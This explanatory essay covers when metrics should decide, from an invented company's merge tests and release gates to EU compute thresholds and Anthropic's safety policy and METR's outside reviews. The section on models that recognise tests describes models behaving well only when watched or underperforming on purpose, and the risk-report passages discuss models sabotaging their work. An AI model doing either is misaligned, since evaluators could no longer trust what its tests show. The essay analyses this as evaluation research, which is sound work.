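The invented company's tests are good enough to block changes but not to approve them. Only 5% of the changes that fail are acceptable, which is few enough to justify blocking them. Of the changes that pass, 60% are acceptable, but approving them would be justified only if nearly all were.

The company can check this by comparing what each policy is worth. Suppose merging an acceptable change adds 1, merging a bad one subtracts 4, and each review subtracts 0.3 from the total. To keep the sums simple, assume reviewers never make mistakes.

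| Policy for the 500 changes | Value of merged changes | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge every passing change unread | 240 − 640 = −400 | 0 | −400 |
| Review all 500 | 245 | 150 | 95 |
| Review only the 400 that pass | 240 | 120 | 120 |

The best policy is to use the tests as a filter. Discarding the 100 failed changes saves 30 in review costs but loses five acceptable changes, for a net gain of 25.

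These costs also show when each level of authority makes sense. If a share *p* of a group of changes is acceptable, the average value of each change is

discard: 0

review: *p* − 0.3

merge unread: *p* − 4(1 − *p*)

Reviewing is better than discarding when *p* is above 30%, and merging unread is better than reviewing when *p* is above 92.5%. The earlier break-even of 80% was lower because it compared merging unread with not merging at all. A company that can afford reviewers should therefore require a higher *p* before it lets the metric replace them.

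Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes the filter more valuable because they can't approve a bad change that the tests have already stopped. If reviewers approve 10% of bad changes and reject 10% of acceptable ones, reviewing only the changes that pass the tests is worth 32, while reviewing all 500 loses 31.5.

### What to do when evidence is missing

The release gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe gives each metric one of three modes: observe, review or block. No single metric can approve a release. The gate promotes a new version of a question-answering system only if none of its test cases has a failure that requires review or blocking. If a case has no results, the gate marks it "not evaluable" and sends the version to a person.

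The gate is equally cautious with faulty results. If a model judge returns a score well outside the allowed range, the gate records an error and flags the result for human review. Changing the score to zero would make the error look like a terrible answer, and changing it to the maximum would make the error a pass.

This protection works only if the software records every missing result. The gate's formula would still count a case as a pass if it had one passing result and no record of its other checks. A company that copies the design should therefore list the results that every case must have.

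A model judge starts in review mode and may block a release only after people have tested it on material like the client's. Before a judge is used for decisions, Zeloni and colleagues recommend testing it on at least 100 cases that two people have labelled independently. The result applies only to that judge with the same instructions and threshold, so people must test it again if the provider updates the model.

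Their experiment with 1,200 answers shows why. They measured how often a judge scored an answer supported by its source documents higher than an unsupported one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, was right 60% of the time, although all its replies were in the correct format and included plausible explanations. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time overall, but only 62% on legal contracts. Newer judges are probably better, and the experiment tested only the judges, not the whole gate.

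### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail is a metric that can block an action but can't count in its favour. Chou and colleagues give the example of rare but damaging failures, which may be enough to stop a launch even when average quality improves.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant with five thresholds. Among other things, a build must pass 95% of safety tests and cite sources in at least 80% of the answers that need them. The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds and rejects one that scores below 70% of any threshold. Engineers decide on the rest. Over 38 runs, the gate rejected two builds, both of which it would have promoted without the metric for citing sources.

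One system and 38 runs can't show that the thresholds are right, and using the same 70% for every metric seems wrong. For safety, 70% of the threshold is 66.5%, so a build that failed three in ten safety tests would go to engineers instead of being rejected. But engineers might reasonably accept a build that takes 16 seconds to answer instead of 15 if its answers are much better.

A metric should block if no gain elsewhere could make up for failing it, as with leaked passwords. If people would sometimes accept a failure in exchange for other gains, someone who can weigh the trade should review the failure.

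### Compute thresholds as a presumption

A metric can also shift the burden of proof without settling the decision. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, text as of July 2026), a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. The provider of a model that counts as posing systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

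According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can then challenge the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model exceptionally poses none, but the classification stands if it can't show this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The threshold matters because the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

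In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using compute this way. More training compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Compute is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a less capable model. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, so they want regulators to use it to choose which models to examine, but not to decide which safeguards those models need.

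Critics argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds ignore computing done after training. A model can become more capable by reasoning for longer or by trying many answers, so one trained with 10²⁴ operations might match another trained with 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that other improvements after training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

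Counting the computing that a model uses after training isn't an easy fix. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. It adds that a model at the level of GPT-4, given 100,000 times as much computing after training, might not make good use of most of the extra until researchers found ways past the points where the gains level off.

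The two sides also disagree about whether outsiders can check how much computing a developer used. Heim and Koessler count verifiability as an advantage, because cloud companies could confirm the amount. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators still rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

These criticisms apply more strongly to treating a model below the threshold as safe than to using the threshold to decide which models to examine first, which Ansari accepts. Like the invented company's tests, the metric supports action in only one direction. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but this helps only if someone notices that a model is dangerous.

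A filter also fails if it catches more models than regulators can examine. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates reached 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year to keep the focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

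Raising the threshold tenfold wouldn't solve the problem for long. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will grow tenfold in about 20 months. But better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. No single threshold can identify both the most advanced models of the day and every model above a fixed level of capability, so regulators have to decide which they want to examine.

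### The case for letting metrics decide more

Strong evidence in psychology suggests that people should follow rules more often than they do. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews, so extra information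 doesn't always improve a judgement.

Even a crude formula can predict better than people do. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes described a study in which people predicted the grades of psychology students from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Adding up the ten pieces of information with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it.

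Rules also help when money is at stake. Suppose the invented company has promised customers faster releases, and the agent passes 387 tasks, three short of the threshold. Because the threshold is fixed, someone has to ask openly for an exception. Without it, a manager could easily decide that 77.4% was good enough, and the next manager could say the same about 76%. The same reasoning applies to AI developers' safety thresholds, where the commercial pressure is much greater. The commitment works only if changing the threshold is harder than meeting it, so the company should decide in advance who may change it and how much notice they must give.

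But these findings don't support the company's 78% rule. Researchers usually built the formulas in these studies from past cases with known outcomes, whereas nobody has checked the 78% against anything. Dawes's equal weights are a good way to rank candidates, but they don't show where to put a threshold. The engineers can also inspect the code itself, whereas the experts in these studies had to predict outcomes they couldn't yet see, such as a student's grades.

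The research suggests a better way to use the engineers' judgment. The company could ask them to choose a few questions to answer about every change, such as whether the change could alter customer data and whether it handles invalid input. The company could then combine the answers with the test results in a simple formula and check the formula against later problems.

### When overrides help

Meehl also gave the classic argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. Cases like this will eventually come up for any rule, but people tend to mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

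In a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov, a formula correctly identified 83% of cases in a test for progressive brain dysfunction. Experienced clinicians identified 58% on their own and 75% when they could see the formula's answer. The formula helped them, but they would have done better by always following it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at 15 companies that used a job test. Managers who more often went against the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner.

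Some people override algorithms well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and 10% did better. The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. People can also catch software errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong.

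An override is therefore most likely to help when someone knows a specific fact that the metric couldn't reflect and that another person can check. "This change alters the billing table, which no test covers" is a good reason to stop a merge, unlike "I don't like the look of it." The company might let any engineer stop a change that the rule would approve, but require a second person's agreement to merge one that the tests have blocked. Under the earlier costs, a blocked change deserves a review if the new fact raises its chance of being acceptable above 30%.

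Sometimes the metric itself is faulty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found several faults in the benchmark, such as marking "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. If the first score had been used, a gate at 78% would have blocked a model that could pass it easily.

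In a case like this, fixing the test is better than granting an exception, because otherwise the same fault will affect the next model. The company should also look for faults when a score is pleasing. If people investigate only disappointing scores, they will correct the errors that lowered scores and leave the ones that raised them. Anthropic does not take any score at face value until someone has read some records of what the model did.

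### Reviewing and withdrawing authority

A metric's authority should have an expiry date, because the evidence for it can become outdated even if the metric stays the same. Suppose a new version of the invented company's agent writes acceptable changes 90% of the time instead of 49%, and the tests still pass 98% of acceptable changes and 63% of bad ones. About 93% of the passing changes would then be acceptable, and so would 33% of the failing ones. With the same costs as before, the company should now merge passing changes unread and review the failing ones. Under the old version, it should have reviewed the passing changes and discarded the failing ones. But the 93% and 33% figures are both close to their break-even points, and the new agent may also be better at writing bad changes that pass. The company should therefore get maintainers' verdicts on a new sample before it changes the rule.

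The company should hold a review before the expiry date if there is a new version of the agent, a change to the tests, a new kind of work or a sudden jump in the pass rate. If it hasn't renewed the evidence by that date, every change, pass or fail, should go to an engineer until it does.

A metric that is no longer useful for one purpose may still be useful for another. Anthropic starts with evaluations that its agents mostly fail, to see what they can learn to do. Once an agent passes nearly all the tasks, the evaluation no longer shows improvement, but a fall in the score can reveal that an update has broken something. Anthropic says it then moves the evaluation to a regression suite, a set of tests that it runs continually to catch such damage.

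The company should log every override with the person's name, the reason and what happened afterwards. After a year, it can compare the overrides with what the rule would have done. If most of the blocked changes that engineers merged worked well, the rule needs changing, and if they caused trouble, overrides should be harder to get. Chou and colleagues recommend that records also cover abandoned and rejected ideas, because otherwise they will mostly contain successes and memorable failures.

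False blocks need a separate check because they leave little trace. Chou and colleagues recommend random audits of rejected ideas. The company could adapt this by having its maintainers read 20 randomly chosen failed changes a month, at a cost of 6. If 5% of failed changes are still acceptable, the maintainers should find about one acceptable change among the 20. If they find four or more, the company should investigate. That would happen in about 2% of months if the true share were still 5%, but in about 89% of months if it had risen to 30%, the point at which failed changes become worth reviewing.

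## How AI developers decide with safety evaluations

The invented company can check its rule by reading a few rejected changes each month, but an AI developer deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can't safely learn from false approvals. Developers therefore publish frontier safety policies, which name the dangerous capabilities they look for and the precautions they plan to take. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these policies.

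### What three policies let a score do

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer assesses | Help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities | Weapons, cyber, manipulation and AI research capabilities, with exploratory work on misalignment |
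| Threshold for AI research | AI progress at double its earlier rate, or models that could replace the whole research staff | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer | AI progress well above historical rates, or full automation of a research team |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal advisory group recommends and company leaders decide | Internal governance bodies |
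| What follows | Planned safeguards and a published risk report | Safeguards before release, and during development at the higher "Critical" level | A written safety case that the company must approve before general release |

None of these policies has a rule like "withhold the model if it scores at least 78%". OpenAI and Google DeepMind set score levels on some of their tests, but reaching one only triggers a closer review. People then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

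The thresholds for AI research also measure different things. OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on how much a model helps each researcher, while Anthropic's is based on how fast models improve. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, since faster researchers may still have to wait for computing time. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

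### From fixed tests to risk reports

Anthropic's first policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require, and it relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the prespecified tests and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained in the policy's changelog that predefined tests might miss new risks or raise an alarm too early, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety margin between current models and the thresholds, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one.

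By early 2026, it was becoming hard to show that a model had not crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current threshold for AI research, but said that ruling out a crossing required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, it rewrote its whole safety policy around risk reports, which it now publishes every three to six months.

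A risk report covers safeguards and ways that harm could happen as well as test results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims in its section on misalignment, including that models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that known misalignment will probably do little harm. This structure resembles Kane's use argument because readers can see which claim a piece of evidence supports and challenge that claim separately.

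At the same time, but for a different reason, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. So it separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

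These two changes are independent, since a developer could replace fixed tests with written arguments and still promise to stop if the argument fails. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The person who led the rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but says the effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how its competitors react.

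### When a low score rules a danger out

Failing a test of a dangerous capability can be strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, even if passing would be very little evidence that the model has it. Suppose any model that could guide someone through making a weapon could also answer a set of textbook questions about the subject. A model that can't answer the questions is then very unlikely to be capable of guiding someone. But a model that answers them all may still be useless in a laboratory, where the difficulty may lie in handling materials or noticing that a step has failed.

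A low score is reassuring only if the test is easier than the dangerous task and the evaluators tried properly to get the model's best performance. They should give the model suitable tools and several attempts, and make sure it isn't failing because it refuses to answer. Anthropic reviewed its policy's first year and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought there was little risk that this had substantially understated its models' abilities.

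We can put invented numbers on this. Say that one model in ten has the dangerous capability:

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, model tried properly | 95% | 40% | 0.9% | 21% |
| Same test, model tried badly | 50% | 20% | 6.5% | 22% |
| Same test, later generation of models | 99% | 95% | 2.2% | 10% |

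In the top row, the chance of danger falls from 10% to under 1% if a model fails the test, but rises only to 20% if it passes. Poor testing makes a fail much less reassuring. Nearly every later model passes, so a pass leaves the chance of danger unchanged.

When that happens, evaluators say the test has saturated. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated by August. A developer can then build a harder test, look at what happens when people use the model, or apply the safeguards as if the danger were real. The last option makes sense if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm.

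### Research automation: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has three conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Second, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

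Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, the factor for one year would be 9 × 9, or 81.

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to the Claude Mythos 5.2 documentation dated one day before that announcement, the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both claims can be true, since the documentation was about a single model and the announcement was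 about where Anthropic's research is heading.

Acting on expectations is reasonable here because a benchmark score shows faster progress only after the research behind that progress is finished. A developer that waited for several such scores might put its safeguards in place too late. But outsiders can check an observed score more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing omits the details of its forecast, including which models the forecast covers and the size and timing of the predicted speed-up.

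METR had examined the observed part of the evidence. From August to October, its staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's figures:

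| Basis for the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of an index combining many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the 95% interval covers error in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. METR also used evidence that it could not publish, so the overall judgement is not based on the figures above alone.

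METR's comparison period isn't quite the baseline in Anthropic's policy, so a factor of 2 in METR's assessment doesn't automatically meet the threshold. The cause of the acceleration matters too. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

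A different metric could have given a very different answer. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The question was how fast the models were improving, and a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still learn nothing from them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier staff survey and asked Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it.

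METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models up to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

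Anthropic's wording was accurate, but it treated the threshold as a sharp line when the measurement was far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

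When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks for misalignment and better internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards. It doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Declaring the threshold met by mistake would waste only some money and effort, so Anthropic has good reason to declare it met while the evidence is still uncertain.

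### Biology: what a trial with novices can show

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Written tests can show that a model knows biology, but not whether it helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to carry out tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

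This trial is better evidence than a multiple-choice test because it measures something much closer to the harm. But so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). These results are compatible both with AI giving no help and with it helping substantially.

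The result also can't rule out the danger in later models. The trial tested mid-2025 models, and a low score only applies to models no more capable than those. Novices may also have become better at using AI since then. Researchers would have to repeat the trial to assess a 2026 model, which takes months, and the developer might release another model before they finish.

Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in September 2026. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The trial couldn't have settled whether Mythos 5.2 reached the higher threshold even if it had used that model, because the threshold concerns how much a model helps a well-funded team, not novices.

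In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. If capability rises gradually, a developer can prepare when a model comes close to the threshold. But after a jump, one model may be clearly below the threshold and the next clearly above it, and the developer will find this out only by testing a model that already exists. Testing models during training and preparing the safeguards for the next threshold early would both help.

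A correct capability evaluation also doesn't protect anyone if the safeguards aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons, but they did not cover these contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August risk report.

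### Models that recognise tests

A safety test can also mislead if the model recognises it. A model might behave well only because it suspects someone is watching, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Suppose evaluators run 300 tests for a harmful behaviour and never see it. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the true rate is probably below 1%. But if the model recognised 240 of the tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only 60 tests count as evidence, and the limit rises to 5%. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no limit on the true rate.

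According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of the model's alignment. The model so often said it might be in a test that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

People disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The system card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), reported that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this suspicion, misbehaviour increased somewhat but stayed at or below the level of previous models. This suggests that recognition had not hidden a drastically worse model. However, the researchers could only suppress signals they had found, and a model may recognise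 a test without saying so. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that recognition is more common than the company believes.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations, or they can read the model's reasoning for signs that it is pretending. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. These checks work only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing and the developer answers honestly.

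### What judgement adds and what it costs

A fixed rule could hardly have handled the evidence on research automation. The tests had saturated, the benchmark index gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and some of the most useful information came from interviews and internal training data. A person can weigh all of this and notice when sources bear on different questions. The earlier argument for fixed rules was strongest where researchers had many past cases with known outcomes, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to build a formula.

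But a written argument is harder to check than a score. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that put the risk from automated research at "very low". It found that the staff survey behind this claim had too few respondents and poorly designed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers who trusted the report would have reached the right conclusion for bad reasons, and the same reasoning might have misled them about the next model.

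Judgement is also easier to adjust in the developer's favour. Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this, because the threshold is meant to identify progress that keeps accelerating. But the revision took effect a week before the date on which METR thinks the threshold may already have been crossed. There is no sign that Anthropic made the change to avoid crossing the threshold, and it later declared the threshold met. Still, if a developer can redefine a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't rely on the threshold alone to restrain the developer.

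Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Before it sees the results, a developer could write down which findings would change its mind. When it acts on a forecast, it could give the forecast to an outside reviewer, who could later publish how accurate it was. Anthropic already records changes to its policy in a public changelog and shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who can report problems anonymously. These measures make it harder to distort a judgement unnoticed, though the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

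### Outside evaluators

The errors in the February report and the understatement in the August one are good arguments for outside review, since METR found both. But "outside review" can mean very different amounts of scrutiny:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests over 10 business days | Could review and edit it |
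| Review of the August report on misalignment | Only the internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR (2026) describes the first as a preliminary assessment, which relied on Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the second, their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". A developer could describe all three as independent evaluation in a press release, so readers need to know what the evaluators saw. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point.

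Even the deepest review had important gaps. METR did not request or receive access to try Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other developers, which would be harmful if faster AI development is dangerous. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping this information secret, and the public can't tell how much each reason mattered. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

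METR says it took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewing organisations must not have a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on AI companies for revenue. An evaluator may still hesitate to publish harsh criticism if it needs the developer's permission for future evaluations. Laws guaranteeing evaluators access would reduce this problem.

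Reviews also tend to arrive after the decision. Anthropic published its risk report on August 14, and METR's review of the section on automated research came out almost 12 weeks later, on November 5. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report, and may later require this. Until then, a reviewer who finds a serious mistake may be too late to affect the release, though the review can still embarrass the company and improve its next report.
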